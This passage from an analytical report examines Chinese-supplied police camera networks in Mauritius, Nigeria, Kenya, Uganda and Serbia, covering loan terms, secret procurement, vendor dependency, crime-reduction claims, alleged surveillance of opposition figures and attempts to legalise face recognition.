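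It was also unclear who held the footage. The government said the police held it, but police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom did. The company answered that the data was stored at the Government Online Centre, a public body. The agreement on hosting the servers was still unfinished in January 2021, which may explain some of the confusion. The police, Mauritius Telecom and the centre are all Mauritian institutions, so the dispute is not evidence that Huawei received data.

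The Hoover paper ranks Mauritius's data protection law among the best in Africa. But section 44 lifts any of the law's protections when the prime minister believes national security, defence or public security requires it. The Safe City code of practice applies this exemption to the system's data. The prime minister could therefore decide both whether the state had to seek rival bids and whether the law protected the people the cameras recorded. Both powers come from Mauritian statutes, so they are weak evidence of norm export.

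### How much of the loan was a gift

The grant element, or gift share of a loan, rests on the idea that a dollar due in the future is worth less than a dollar today, as Scott (2017) explains in *The grant element method of measuring the concessionality of loans*. Each payment therefore has to be discounted before it can be compared with the sum lent. The IMF's *Calculation of Grant Element* uses this definition:

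grant element = (F − PV) ÷ F

F is the amount lent. PV, the present value, is the sum of the payments, each divided by (1 + *d*)^*t*, where *t* is the year of the payment and *d* is the discount rate.

The table shows payments in selected years on $100 of the Mauritian loan, assuming that the bank pays it out at once and using a discount rate of 5 per cent. Mauritius Telecom pays $2 of interest a year for seven years. From year 8 to year 20 it also repays the principal in 13 equal instalments of $7.69, and the interest shrinks with the balance.

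| Year | Interest ($) | Principal ($) | Total ($) | Divide by | Value today ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.050 | 1.90 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.407 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 7.69 | 9.69 | 1.477 | 6.56 |
| 14 | 1.08 | 7.69 | 8.77 | 1.980 | 4.43 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 7.69 | 7.85 | 2.653 | 2.96 |
| All 20 years | 28.00 | 100.00 | 128.00 | | 70.81 |

For every $100 borrowed, the repayments are worth $70.81 today, so the grant element is 29.2 per cent, equivalent to a gift of about $21.5 million on the whole loan. With half-yearly payments starting at the end of year 7 as in AidData's schedule, the grant element drops to about 28 per cent.

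The IMF's *Debt Limits Policy* normally treats a loan as concessional if its grant element is at least 35 per cent, using the same 5 per cent discount rate. The Mauritian loan is not concessional by this standard, though these loans are often described that way. It would have needed an interest rate of about 1.4 per cent to qualify. The IMF uses the test to limit borrowing by countries in its programmes, so failing it does not make a loan a bad one.

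The result depends heavily on the discount rate, as the same calculation for both loans shows.

| Discount rate | Mauritius, 2% interest | Nigeria, 2.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| 5% | 29.2% | 24.3% |
| 6% | 36.5% | 31.9% |
| 10% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

Comparing grant elements requires checking the discount rate behind each figure. At a rate of about 5.8 per cent, the Mauritian loan would pass the IMF's test on its existing terms. AidData lists grant elements of 56 per cent for Mauritius and 52 per cent for Nigeria, roughly double the results at 5 per cent. A 10 per cent discount rate and half-yearly payments reproduce its figures. A World Bank data note on 23degrees describes 10 per cent as the conventional rate for a looser test, which requires a grant element of only 25 per cent.

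The grant element could be smaller than 29 per cent. Any fees would reduce it, and AidData's record does not list any. Scott notes that counting from the date of signing overstates the grant element when the money arrives later. In June 2021, three years after signing, the outstanding balance was only $65 million.

The price matters more than either. The police's lease payments are worth about $290 million, discounted at the same 5 per cent. If the rent is 8 per cent too high, the overcharge would exceed the bank's entire subsidy. Without a tender or an open contract, nobody can rule that out.

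### Debt, maintenance and secrecy

These two cases show three ways in which a buyer can get stuck, and the loan is not equally to blame for them.

The debt comes from the loan, and it can outlast the equipment. Nigeria will still be paying in 2030 for a network that was failing by 2013. Mauritius Telecom's last instalment is due in 2038, nearly 19 years after the command centre opened, and some of the equipment had already gone out of production by early 2021. A government that had sold bonds to buy the same equipment would have the same problem, and would owe more if the interest rate were higher. The Chinese loans let buyers order larger systems and delay repayment. Nigeria could order a $470 million system with $70.5 million of its own money, and the people who ordered it did not have to find the money to repay the principal.

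Wairagala Wakabi, a co-editor of the IDS report, argues in CIVICUS's *AI* that Chinese loans make these packages affordable at first but leave governments dependent on outside vendors for maintenance and upgrades. Nigeria is a poor example of this, because the state did not provide the power, staff and budget its network needed. There is no sign that ZTE withheld spare parts or that a clause kept other companies out. Any large network would have had the same needs, even one bought with cash. The loan may have contributed to the problem indirectly, because it covered equipment but not running costs, which makes it easy for a government to buy more than it can operate.

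Mauritius fits Wakabi's argument better, though the evidence is thin. In August 2026 Dev Sunassy, a member of the political group Linion Moris, asked the country's Financial Crimes Commission to investigate the renewal of the contract for the system's central software and servers. Sunassy alleges that two companies bid and that the authorities chose the bid that was about Rs700 million higher, according to Le Mauricien's *FCC*. If two companies did bid, the system is at least partly open to competition. Paying more to keep an existing supplier would be a clear case of lock-in, but the article does not name the companies, and the allegation is so far unproven.

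The secrecy clause that stopped the Mauritian auditors was in a lease between the police and a Mauritian company. The bank was not a party to the lease, and one financed by a local bank could have included the same clause. Nigeria's agreement with ZTE also reportedly barred public discussion of many aspects of the project, according to Morris. Yet the loan is the best-documented part of the Nigerian deal, because Nigeria's debt office publishes what the country owes. The gaps are in the government's records of subcontractors and deliveries.

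It is harder to judge how far the lender was responsible for the lack of tenders, which would have given the public some prices to compare. In both countries the government chose the Chinese supplier about four months before the bank signed the loan. Each government may have made that choice because it expected a loan tied to the supplier, as Pakistan did in Islamabad. The Hoover paper describes this as likely for Mauritius, but the inference is based on China's usual practice because the loan agreement is also confidential.

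## Kenya and Uganda: police camera networks, crime and the opposition

Kenya and Uganda both have police cameras from Huawei, and neither government is known to have borrowed from a Chinese state bank for them. In Kenya, the largest mobile operator, Safaricom, built the network with Huawei and let the government pay later. In Uganda, Standard Chartered, a British bank, arranged a commercial loan. If soft Chinese credit were the main cause of secrecy, missing tenders and dependency, these two deals should have less of those problems than the ones in Nigeria and Mauritius.

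### Kenya: a telephone company gives the credit

Kenya had first planned to use Chinese finance for a police network. Only Chinese firms could bid in the 2012 tender, according to the Kenya National Assembly's *Report of the Departmental Committee on Administration and National Security* (2014). ZTE won, and Huawei, which had failed the technical evaluation, appealed without success. The head of the public service then cancelled the award after complaints that the price was inflated.

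In March 2014 the interior ministry gave up on tenders. The police asked on 24 March for permission to buy directly and got it the next day, and the ministry awarded the contract to Safaricom on 8 May. Huawei returned as Safaricom's supplier. The Standard's *Safaricom reveals Huawei involvement in CCTV tender* reports that Safaricom confirmed this to MPs in June.

The network was to cover Nairobi and Mombasa. The ministry planned to pay for it as follows.

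| Item | Billion Kenyan shillings |
|---|---|
| Building the network | 12.7 |
| Maintenance for five years | 2.2 |
| Taxes | 3.9 |
| Price including tax | 18.8 |
| Less: radio spectrum handed to Safaricom | 6.75 |
| Left to pay in cash | 12.0 |

The usual figure for Safaricom's contract, Sh14.9 billion, is the price before tax, or about $166 million at the Treasury's exchange rate. The Treasury planned to pay through supplier credit, with four yearly payments of Sh3 billion from 2015–16 to 2018–19, after a year's grace. Safaricom was willing to wait up to seven years. The breakdown has no line for interest, so the price probably included any charge for the delay. Safaricom would also get spectrum, valued at $75 million without an auction, for its own commercial 4G service.

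On 5 June, MPs halted the signing of Safaricom's contract to find out whether the law allowed a purchase without competition and whether the price was fair. Nation's *Safaricom to face MPs over Sh15bn security contract* predicted that favourable payment terms would be one of the company's strongest arguments, so the credit seems to have helped the sale.

The committee cleared the deal in July. Kenyan law allowed direct purchase if the need was urgent and unforeseeable and the buyer's own delay had not caused it. The MPs cited terrorist attacks, including the one on Nairobi's Westgate shopping centre. The need was urgent, but the MPs' report describes 12 years of failed attempts to replace the police communication system, which makes it hard to call the need unforeseeable. The majority leader, Aden Duale, later proposed that Safaricom give 30 to 40 per cent of the work to local firms, according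 to Business Daily's *Duale proposes changes in Safaricom security deal*.

Telecoms experts warned of lock-in because the network runs on Huawei's own broadband technology. They predicted in Business Daily's *Taxpayers to fork out Sh22bn for national security network* that the government would have to give Safaricom the rest of the country too, since another company's system would not be compatible. The committee put the cost of that extension at Sh21 billion, more than the original contract.

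The unpaid bill is firmer evidence of dependency. Safaricom received Sh7.5 billion in one payment, and its chief executive, Bob Collymore, said the government would pay the other Sh7.4 billion in quarterly instalments of Sh939 million, according to Business Daily's *Safaricom gets Sh7.5 billion payout for security network job*. At that rate, the government would have cleared the debt in two years. The two sums add up to the full pre-tax price in cash, so it is unclear what happened to the plan to pay partly in spectrum.

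The Kenyan government fell behind on its payments to Safaricom. In 2020 parliament's budget committee said the company had signalled that it would disable the system over the arrears, according to Money in Africa. By 2021 the government had paid about Sh11.9 billion, according to Billionaires.Africa, and had budgeted another Sh1.5 billion. Safaricom had assured MPs in 2014 that its role would end with design and construction and that the police would run the network. If the company could still switch the cameras off four years after finishing them, the police depended on it, though it was a Kenyan creditor rather than a foreign one.

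### Did the cameras reduce crime?

Huawei claimed that crime in the parts of Kenya covered by its systems fell by 46 per cent from 2014 to 2015. CSIS compared this claim with figures from Kenya's National Police Service, which showed a smaller fall in Nairobi that year and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before Huawei's system was installed.

The two sets of figures may cover different areas. If Huawei counted only the streets near its cameras while the police counted whole cities, both could be correct, and some offenders may have moved a few streets away. The timing is a bigger problem for Huawei's figures. CSIS dates the equipment to 2014, but Safaricom only began installing it that year and finished by March 2016. The network was still under construction for most of the year in which crime supposedly fell by almost half.

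The rise in 2017 doesn't show that the cameras failed, either. Police statistics count only the crimes that people report and officers record, and a force with better communications may record more.

As in Ecuador, a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the cameras reduced crime, because much else can change at the same time. Governments also tend to buy cameras after an unusually bad year, and a better year often follows anyway. Suppose that recorded crimes fall from 1,000 to 900 in a city with new cameras, and from 1,000 to 920 in similar cities without them. The before-and-after comparison suggests that the cameras prevented 100 crimes, while the comparison with other cities suggests only 20. Even that lower estimate assumes that crime would otherwise have followed the same trend in all the cities.

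Uganda's government gave its parliament even weaker evidence. In April 2019 Obiga Kania, a junior interior minister, said that reports of petty crime in Kampala had declined since the first cameras went up. Peter Okot, an opposition MP, noticed that the crime table before parliament stopped in 2015 and asked where the figures for the next three years were. Kania replied but did not answer the question.

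Wakabi and Tony Roberts, who produced the IDS report on 11 African countries, found no evidence that such systems reduce crime, according to ADF. That doesn't prove the cameras have no effect, but the suppliers and ministers who claim they reduce crime also hold the data that could test the claim.

### Uganda: a commercial loan with classified papers

In 2014 Huawei gave the Ugandan government 20 cameras, which it valued at $750,000, and the next year it became the government's sole information and communications partner. In May 2018 President Yoweri Museveni signed a $126 million contract with the company, after a classified contest between two Chinese bidders. Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019) reported these details in a Wall Street Journal investigation of Huawei's work in Africa.

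Uganda's government presented the cameras as its answer to a series of shootings that killed an MP, a police commander and several Muslim clerics. According to the Parliament of Uganda's *Gov't to borrow US$104 million for cameras* (2018), the government planned to borrow $104 million and provide the other $22 million itself.

David Bahati, a junior finance minister, told MPs that the usual lenders would not support a project of this kind. He said the World Bank concentrated on social and economic development and "EXIM Bank" on infrastructure. If he meant China Eximbank, the explanation is odd, because it had already financed police networks in Pakistan, Nigeria and Mauritius.

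The loan terms in the record of the debate, published by the Parliament of Uganda (2019), suggest that this was foreign borrowing. English law governs the loan, any arbitration takes place in Britain, and the committee that examined it worried about exchange rates. Several MPs thought the loan was domestic because Standard Chartered has a Ugandan branch, but the bank was only the lead bank in a group. When one MP asked who was providing the money, the ministers did not answer.

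The loan ran for 12 years, including a three-year grace period. Bahati said the interest rate was 5 per cent, but MPs spoke of 8 per cent. If Uganda drew the whole sum at once and repaid it in nine equal yearly instalments after the grace period, it would pay about $42 million in interest at the lower rate and $67 million at the higher one. Using the IMF's 5 per cent discount rate, the loan's grant element is zero at 5 per cent interest and minus 19 per cent at 8 per cent interest.

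Both figures may be right. Allan Ssewanyana, who opposed the loan, said deductions would leave only $86 million to spend, and the papers before parliament included a loan agreement for that amount. A borrower who receives $86 million but repays $104 million at 5 per cent interest pays an effective rate of about 8.1 per cent.

Nobody in the debate explained the deductions. They may have been for insurance, because the committee wanted the government to negotiate a premium that matched the risk and to buy the cover in Uganda. The request to buy cover in Uganda suggests that the insurer was foreign, but nobody named it. If it was Sinosure, the Chinese state had a part in this sale after all, through insurance that Uganda paid for.

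Although the lender was commercial, much of the file was classified, so the committee could confirm compliance with only half of the borrowing guidelines. The government had also signed with Huawei before parliament approved the loan. Okot dated the contract to August 2018, eight months before the vote, and the Journal dated it three months earlier. Kania told MPs that the contractor was working slowly because the state had not paid. By then Kampala had 1,756 new cameras, 446 of them still unconnected. Rejecting the loan would have meant abandoning a half-built system, and parliament approved it on 25 April 2019. PML Daily's *Parliament approves UGX389b loan for CCTV cameras* (2019) reported that the committee had warned that the loan was too expensive.

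Kenya and Uganda both bought their camera networks without open competition, and Uganda did so largely in secret. The credit came from a mobile operator in Kenya and commercial banks in Uganda, which weakens the argument that Chinese state lending causes these faults. They seem to be common in police purchases regardless of the lender.

### Upkeep in Uganda from 2019 to 2026

During the loan debate, Annet Nyakecho, an MP who supported the project, asked how the government planned to maintain the cameras. Kania answered that Huawei would train police recruits before handing the system over.

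Five years later Museveni demanded to know why the cameras had poor night vision, according to The Standard's *Museveni Demands Answers Over Non-Functional CCTV Cameras, Digital Number Plate Delays* (2024). One MP complained that police had no pictures of the people who killed an officer near a camera. In Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question*, the police force's acting technology director blamed dust and rain and asked for timely maintenance. A parliamentary committee refused to release Shs26 billion for repairs until someone had reviewed the whole project, according to Galaxy FM's *Defence committee dismisses Police’s Shs 26 billion request*. In March 2025 the police nevertheless asked for $62 million to expand the network in a third phase, according to Kampala Post's *Police Seeks $62M to Expand National CCTV Network* (2025).

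Huawei no longer maintains the system. In a letter of 23 May 2026, Museveni wrote that the interior ministry had given the work to a Ugandan firm, Dealan Associates, according to Sanyu FM's *Museveni Orders Probe In CCTV Payment Scandal* (2026). The station links the change to 2019 sanctions on Huawei. That year's US measure restricted sales of US technology to Huawei. It did not bar Uganda from employing the company, though it may have made spare parts harder to get.

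The change of contractor is some evidence against dependency on Huawei, but the cameras' poor record makes it hard to tell how well a local firm can maintain them. Museveni wrote that at one point there was no budget to pay Dealan, and that the finance ministry then found Shs31.37 billion. In the letter he also relayed allegations of corruption in the ministry and the police over these payments, and he ordered an inquiry.

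### The reported help from Huawei's technicians

The most serious allegation against Huawei in Uganda is about access to private messages and has little to do with street cameras. Parkinson and colleagues reported that in December 2018 a police cyber unit in Kampala spent several days trying to read the messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star and opposition MP whose legal name is Robert Kyagulanyi. When the officers failed, they asked Huawei technicians in their offices for help, and the technicians got them into Wine's WhatsApp group within two days. The police found the names of 11 politicians whom Wine planned to bring on stage at a concert, and they arrested dozens of organisers and guests.

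The Journal's account comes mainly from unnamed Ugandan security officials. Its reporters also saw internal police documents that identified the Huawei engineers, and an official showed them screenshots of the chats. The screenshots are good evidence that the police read the messages, but they cannot show who helped. The police documents could show who did, but the Journal did not publish them.

In Zambia, Huawei was building data centres and telephone towers under a digital programme that China Eximbank largely financed. Two officials told the Journal that Huawei employees in a cybercrime unit at the telecoms regulator helped find bloggers who had criticised President Edgar Lungu. Police arrested the bloggers in April 2019.

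More of the Zambian evidence is public. The ruling party posted on Facebook that month, long before the investigation appeared, that police working with Huawei's experts had tracked the bloggers down. Its spokesman, Antonio Mwanza, told the Journal on the record that the regulator worked with Huawei against "fake news". The party had no obvious reason to invent Huawei's part, though it could have exaggerated the help to frighten critics.

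Huawei rejected both accounts completely and said, "We have neither the contracts, nor the capabilities, to do so." It said its own investigation had cleared its employees and that it had no business with the Zambian unit. Uganda's government spokesman confirmed Huawei technicians worked with the police and intelligence agencies but would not discuss interception. Both governments denied the report after it was published, according to SecurityWeek.

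The Journal also said it had found no evidence that China's government spied through these operations, that Huawei's executives in China knew of them, or that anything particular to Huawei's networks made them possible. The allegation is therefore that local employees helped a customer, which is not evidence that data went to China.

Later accounts often do not distinguish the cameras, the spyware and the staff. Huawei supplied Kampala's street cameras, which film public places and can recognise number plates and faces. Spyware gives access to what is on a person's phone, and Uganda's did not come from Huawei, though Huawei employees allegedly used their skills to help with it. Ugandan officials said that the spyware resembled an Israeli product and that five Israeli government technicians had trained them to use it. Neither replacing every Huawei camera in Kampala nor banning spyware sales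 to the police would have removed both tools. Counts of Huawei projects do not capture the difference between them, including the counts that *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Carter and Carter, uses to estimate a statistical link to repression.

The camera deal and the cyber unit overlapped, however. The Journal reports that work on the safe city project began in July 2018 with a digital surveillance unit at police headquarters and more cameras. Parliament had not yet approved the bank loan when police read Wine's messages, so the loan cannot have paid for the operation. But the government's $16.3 million advance to Huawei may have funded some of the unit's premises or equipment.

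The training is better evidence of norm export than the cameras are. In May 2017 Uganda sent dozens of police officers to the public security ministry in Beijing and then to Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. Ugandan officials say Huawei executives recommended that the officers study Algeria's surveillance system, and Uganda's police chief later signed an agreement for Algerian advisers. Huawei says it never sold a safe city system in Algeria. The visits may have taught the police better methods, but the government already wanted to spy on its opponents. Museveni had asked for tools to monitor critics online years before the trip, and Ugandan agencies had used European spyware around the 2016 election.

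### Cameras and protesters

When the cameras went up in Kampala, some opposition politicians expected the police to use them against demonstrators. Ingrid Turinawe of the Forum for Democratic Change called the project a tool "to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in the South China Morning Post article *Uganda spends US$126 million on CCTV system*. But the shadow security minister, Muhammad Nsereko, supported cameras in the 2019 debate and only wanted a cheaper way to install them.

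In April 2026 Wakabi told CIVICUS that Uganda's government was using cameras with face recognition to identify and monitor protesters, critics and opposition leaders, even after protests had ended. Wakabi knows the region, but the interview does not describe individual cases. Court files in which the police relied on a face match would be stronger evidence and also show how often the matches were wrong.

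Wakabi named Uganda and Zimbabwe, but not Kenya, as countries that use face recognition to suppress dissent. This doesn't rule out such use by the Kenyan police. Their network has 1,800 cameras, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, and could film a march in central Nairobi as easily as a robbery.

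## Serbia: Huawei cameras and the attempt to legalise face recognition

Uganda's government wanted to spy on its opponents before Huawei hosted its police officers, so it is hard to tell which habits, if any, came with the equipment. Serbia is a better test of norm export because its data protection law closely follows that of the European Union, which it hopes to join. Its interior ministry still bought Huawei cameras capable of face recognition, then tried twice to change the law so that the police could use that feature.

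### The agreement and the money

The ministry's chronology, given to a Belgrade digital-rights group and published in SHARE Foundation's *New surveillance cameras in Belgrade*, dates its first talks with Huawei to 2011, under an economic cooperation agreement that Serbia and China had signed in 2009. A memorandum followed in 2014. In 2017 the ministry and Huawei signed a "strategic partnership" covering safe city technology and eLTE, Huawei's wireless network for police communications. The broadcaster RFE/RL traces the project to a later event, a road death in Belgrade in 2014. The driver fled to China, and Serbian police sent photographs of the suspect to Chinese police, who made an arrest three days later with the help of a surveillance network that includes face recognition. The arrest may well have impressed Serbian officials.

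The price is secret, but critics have estimated it at tens of millions of euros (Euronews 2021). According to the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, a think tank, the government approved the agreement so that the ministry could pay from the state budget, as part of a traffic camera project. There is no known loan or discount for the cameras. We can therefore learn from Belgrade how equipment and a close relationship with a supplier affect a country's rules, but little about the effect of credit.

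Gifts did help fund data centres. *Deep Down in the Stack* (Jagtiani, 2025), a German Marshall Fund study, records a grant from China's aid agency for Huawei cloud equipment in the state data centre in Kragujevac, and $2 million from Huawei for a separate centre run by the city. Smaller towns bought Chinese-made cameras with their own money. Jagtiani cites an RFE/RL investigation that found 42 local governments giving contracts exclusively to one Serbian importer, Macchina Security. In some places the town pays for the cameras and the interior ministry uses them.

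In early 2019 the interior minister, Nebojša Stefanović, announced 1,000 cameras at 800 locations in Belgrade. A ministry document later gave a total of up to 8,100, according to *Facial recognition camera projects raise concerns in Eastern Europe* (2021). Of these, 2,500 were for traffic poles, 3,500 were mobile, 600 were for police vehicles and 1,500 were for officers' uniforms, so fewer than a third were fixed street cameras. The number in service is less certain. By 2022 volunteers working with SHARE had mapped about 2,000 cameras across Serbia, most of them in Belgrade, and they will have missed some.

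In March 2024 the ministry made a confidential purchase to expand the eLTE network further, with capacity for another 3,500 cameras, according to *Serbia is secretly expanding Chinese surveillance system despite EU warnings*, which relays documents that RFE/RL obtained.

### The case study that Huawei removed

Much of what the public knows about the system's early years comes from SHARE's campaign. In 2019 the group asked the ministry where the cameras would go, how it had chosen the places and what it had bought. The ministry classified the procurement papers and replied that no document contained the analysis of crime locations that the police director had described on television.

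SHARE then found more detail in a case study on Huawei's own website, which it summarised in *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019). Huawei wrote that it had begun with nine test cameras at five places, including the ministry's headquarters and a sports arena, and had then installed 100 cameras at more than 60 sites. The system kept footage for up to a year. The plan was to cover all of Belgrade and eventually the whole country. By the morning of 30 March, shortly after SHARE published its summary, Huawei had taken the page down, but an archived copy survived.

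The case study also said that the test cameras had successfully performed face recognition and behaviour analysis. According to Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023), the government has since maintained that it installed the cameras but never acquired face recognition software. Both statements could be true if Huawei demonstrated software that the ministry never bought. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Biometrics in Belgrade* suggested that the police could activate face recognition "with the turn of a switch", but without the software they would first have to find a supplier.

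SHARE and its allies formed an initiative called Thousands of Cameras, asked residents to photograph newly installed cameras and made a short documentary. They also examined the legal paperwork, which was the weakest part of the ministry's project.

### Two impact assessments and two bills

Serbia's new data protection law took effect in August 2019. It requires an impact assessment for a project like this, setting out the risks to people whose data the police will process and the safeguards against them. SHARE had asked for an assessment earlier that year, and the ministry had answered that the law did not yet apply. The ministry later produced one, but SHARE and two other groups concluded that it did not meet the legal requirements, as they explain in *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade*. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy objected in *Analiza procene uticaja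 obrade na zaštitu podataka* (2020) that the ministry had not shown that such invasive technology was proportionate. The ministry had cited countries that rely heavily on cameras and overlooked the growing number of bans and restrictions elsewhere.

Milan Marinović, the data protection commissioner, who is independent of the ministry, rejected two assessments. The police keep a database of wanted and missing people, and the state holds another with photographs of everyone with an identity card or passport. Marinović told RFE/RL that the ministry had not provided enough safeguards to ensure that searches would be limited to wanted or missing people.

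In 2021 the ministry drafted a Law on Internal Affairs to provide the missing legal basis for face recognition. SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* warned that the draft would make Serbia the first European country with permanent, indiscriminate biometric surveillance of public places. Civil liberties groups protested and enlisted members of the European Parliament, and the government withdrew the draft after two days.

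The ministry presented new drafts in December 2022. SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws* describes two kinds of search in them. An automated search would run in real time and look only for chosen people or in chosen places. A "semi-automated" search would go through earlier recordings to identify someone or trace their movements. SHARE said the fundamental problems remained. Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act* (2022) reports that the police's professional association welcomed the bill and pointed out that EU countries had long debated face recognition too. Public pressure stopped this bill as well. In January 2023 the prime minister, Ana Brnabić, discussed the disputed provisions with ministries and critics, and Global Voices expected another attempt.

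The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026) reports that the next police bill does not mention biometric technology. But an unnamed ministry source says in the same article that the ministry has bought and installed two face recognition programs, NeoFace Watch from the Japanese company NEC and FindFace from Russia's NtechLab, and that both are operational. The ministry and the two companies did not comment. Some older evidence fits the source's account. The ministry's 2019 procurement plan listed an NEC face recognition system, though the official tender never appeared, and an NtechLab co-founder named Serbia among the company's markets in 2020.

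If the source is right, the ministry has stopped seeking parliament's permission and gone ahead without it. Marinović said in 2022 that face recognition would stay illegal until Serbia had a proper framework for it, and a bill that leaves out biometrics does not provide one.

### Face recognition and the protests

Cameras can discourage protest even if nobody is running face recognition. According to an AP report carried by ANSA (2019), some protesters in Belgrade had second thoughts about joining anti-government demonstrations when the cameras first appeared.

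The best-documented test came in late 2021, when Serbians protested for weeks against a planned lithium mine. Photographs showed what looked like plainclothes officers filming the crowd with a Huawei device, and more than 1,000 people later received fines for traffic offences such as blocking roads. Some of those fined said no officer had checked their identity. Marinović inspected the ministry and found that it had not used face recognition. The device was a police radio with a camera, which the ministry said had no face recognition function.

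RFE/RL's reporters found no use of face recognition either, but they learned from court records how the police had identified protesters. Officers filmed the crowds on orders, and at one station colleagues watched the footage and named the people they knew. Others searched social media for matching faces. Some officers testified that they had a quota of people to identify. Judges threw out several cases because the police could not prove that they had told people about the filming. Tara Petrović, a researcher at the legal group Civic Initiatives, called the method "a system of low-tech facial recognition". The police were already identifying protesters from video, and software would make this faster and cheaper.

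A larger protest movement began in November 2024, after a railway station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad and killed 16 people. RFE/RL's *Serbian President Vucic Vows To Resign, Announces Early Elections* reports that the movement was still strong in 2026, when President Aleksandar Vučić promised to resign and hold early elections. The evidence of face recognition at these protests is thin. The Geopost's source says the software works but does not describe any protester whom the police identified with it. Privacy International's *Serbia’s Expanding Surveillance Network Raises Privacy and Legal Concerns* summarises an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), which found biometric and other surveillance technologies spreading through schools, hospitals and public transport. This shows that surveillance capability is growing across many institutions, but not what the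 police did with it at demonstrations.

During this period, someone leaked airport camera footage of an activist, Nikola Ristić. This proven abuse required no AI, so a ban on face recognition would not have prevented it. According to Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software, the commissioner could not establish who leaked the footage because the airport had no written agreements with the agencies using its cameras and an "unlimited number of people" could access them.

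### Does the technology bring its norms with it?

According to the argument that selling equipment also exports norms, a supplier promotes a way of policing along with its product, and the government that buys the product adopts the practice. The government then finds that its law forbids what the equipment can do, and changes the law to allow it. Its rules end up resembling those of the supplier's country, even if nobody in that country asked for the change.

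Serbia clearly supports the claim about promotion. Huawei offered the ministry a complete model of policing, with command centres and behaviour analysis, and presented an arrest in China as a success story. But a company from any country would advertise its product's functions, so the offer shows that Huawei was keen to sell and is not yet evidence that it spreads Chinese rules.

Serbia also bought the equipment, but the evidence that it adopted the practice is weaker. For years the police seem to have used the cameras as ordinary video surveillance. If they now run face recognition, they use Japanese and Russian programs, according to the ministry source. BIRN has also reported that the ministry bought Griffeye, Swedish software with face recognition. Huawei cameras can supply the images, but the ministry's pursuit of software from other countries suggests that it wants face recognition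 for its own reasons.

Serbia supports the argument most strongly through the pressure on its law. "They first bought the equipment and then tried to legalize it," said Andrej Petrovski, SHARE's director of technology. The ministry had thousands of cameras with a feature it could not use, so it had a reason to keep trying to legalise that feature and something to lose if it failed. Yet parliament never passed either bill. The government may also have planned the law and the purchase together, in which case the cameras did not cause the bills.

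Even a bill that passed would count as an export of Chinese norms only if it contained something recognisably Chinese, and the known provisions do not. The 2022 drafts separated live searches from searches of recordings, as the EU's AI Act also does. Serbia's democracy rating fell in the years when Chinese technology spread, but that correlation cannot show whether one caused the other or a third factor caused both.

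### The pull of European law

European rules have influenced Serbian law much more clearly than Chinese rules have. Jagtiani quotes Bojan Perkov of SHARE as saying that Serbia's data protection law follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation "almost to the point of literal translation". Because the law required the ministry to write an impact assessment, campaigners could demand one, and Marinović had grounds to reject the one it produced. Without that requirement, the ministry might have activated face recognition in 2019 with little public argument.

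The law is much weaker in enforcement than on paper. Its fines stop at about €17,000, while EU fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Jagtiani notes that the law does not cover video surveillance specifically and that the commissioner's office lacks resources. The secret expansion of 2024 came after both bills had failed, so defeat on the legislation does not stop the ministry from buying more equipment.

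Joining the EU would not rule out face recognition in Serbia either. A 2024 BIRN report, described in Biometric Update's *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*, warned that the AI Act does not prohibit biometric identification in public places. That warning is too broad, because the Act bans live use by the police, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and responses to terrorist threats. But a member state may pass a law to use the exceptions, so Serbia could legalise a good deal of face recognition and still follow European practice.

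### Training courses and technical standards

Courses for foreign officials are a more direct way to export norms than cameras, since a teacher can explain how to use a system and what rules to write for it. In 2018 Freedom House found that 36 of the 65 countries it studied had participants in Chinese seminars on new media or information management. Its most striking example was Vietnam, where officials attended a course in 2017 and the government introduced a cybersecurity law much like China's the following year. The timing is consistent with the course having influenced the law, but Vietnam's one-party state had already censored the internet for many years, and its lawyers could have copied China's published law without attending a course.

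The reported effect in Uganda is more specific. If Huawei steered Ugandan police towards Algerian advisers, as Ugandan officials say, the police's 2017 trip to China changed where they went for help, but not whether they wanted to watch the opposition. In Serbia, RFE/RL traces the ministry's interest to the arrest in China, and neither it nor SHARE connects the bills to a course. Jagtiani lists knowledge-sharing and influence over standards bodies as ways to spread a regulatory model, but describes this as a general risk and gives no Serbian example.

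Technical standards are a slower way for vendors to influence policy. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes standards that are voluntary unless a government writes them into a regulation or contract. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua were among the companies proposing ITU standards for face recognition and video monitoring, and that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. The proposals show what the companies wanted, but they are not evidence that any police force changed its conduct as a result.

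Belgrade's cameras already use one ITU standard, according to Huawei's case study. It is H.265, a method of compressing video that manufacturers around the world use, and it does not affect whom the police may film. A standard for face recognition could have more influence if it required, for example, that every system support watch lists or record a person's ethnicity, because any tender that copied it would then ask for those functions. Proving such influence would require a tender that cites the standard and asks for a function the police would not otherwise have ordered. Nobody outside the government can check this for Belgrade, because the ministry has kept the procurement papers confidential.

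## Zimbabwe, Papua New Guinea and the African Union: does data reach the supplier?

Writers who warn that Chinese suppliers collect data from the systems they sell usually cite three cases: a face recognition agreement in Zimbabwe, a government data centre in Papua New Guinea and the headquarters of the African Union (AU) in Ethiopia. All three concern data leaving the country, and the evidence for each is of a different kind. Data can also spread within a country without going to a foreign supplier, as when Ecuador's intelligence agency received ECU 911's video or American police forces share records with one another.

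### Four routes by which data can leave

The buyer may agree in the contract to give the supplier copies of its data, which an official then sends or makes available through a connection. Firewalls and encryption don't prevent this, because the buyer has authorised the transfer. The safeguards are legal: a published contract, a data protection law that restricts transfers abroad, and a regulator willing to refuse them. The buyer can also insist on a clause that bars the supplier from using the data to train software.

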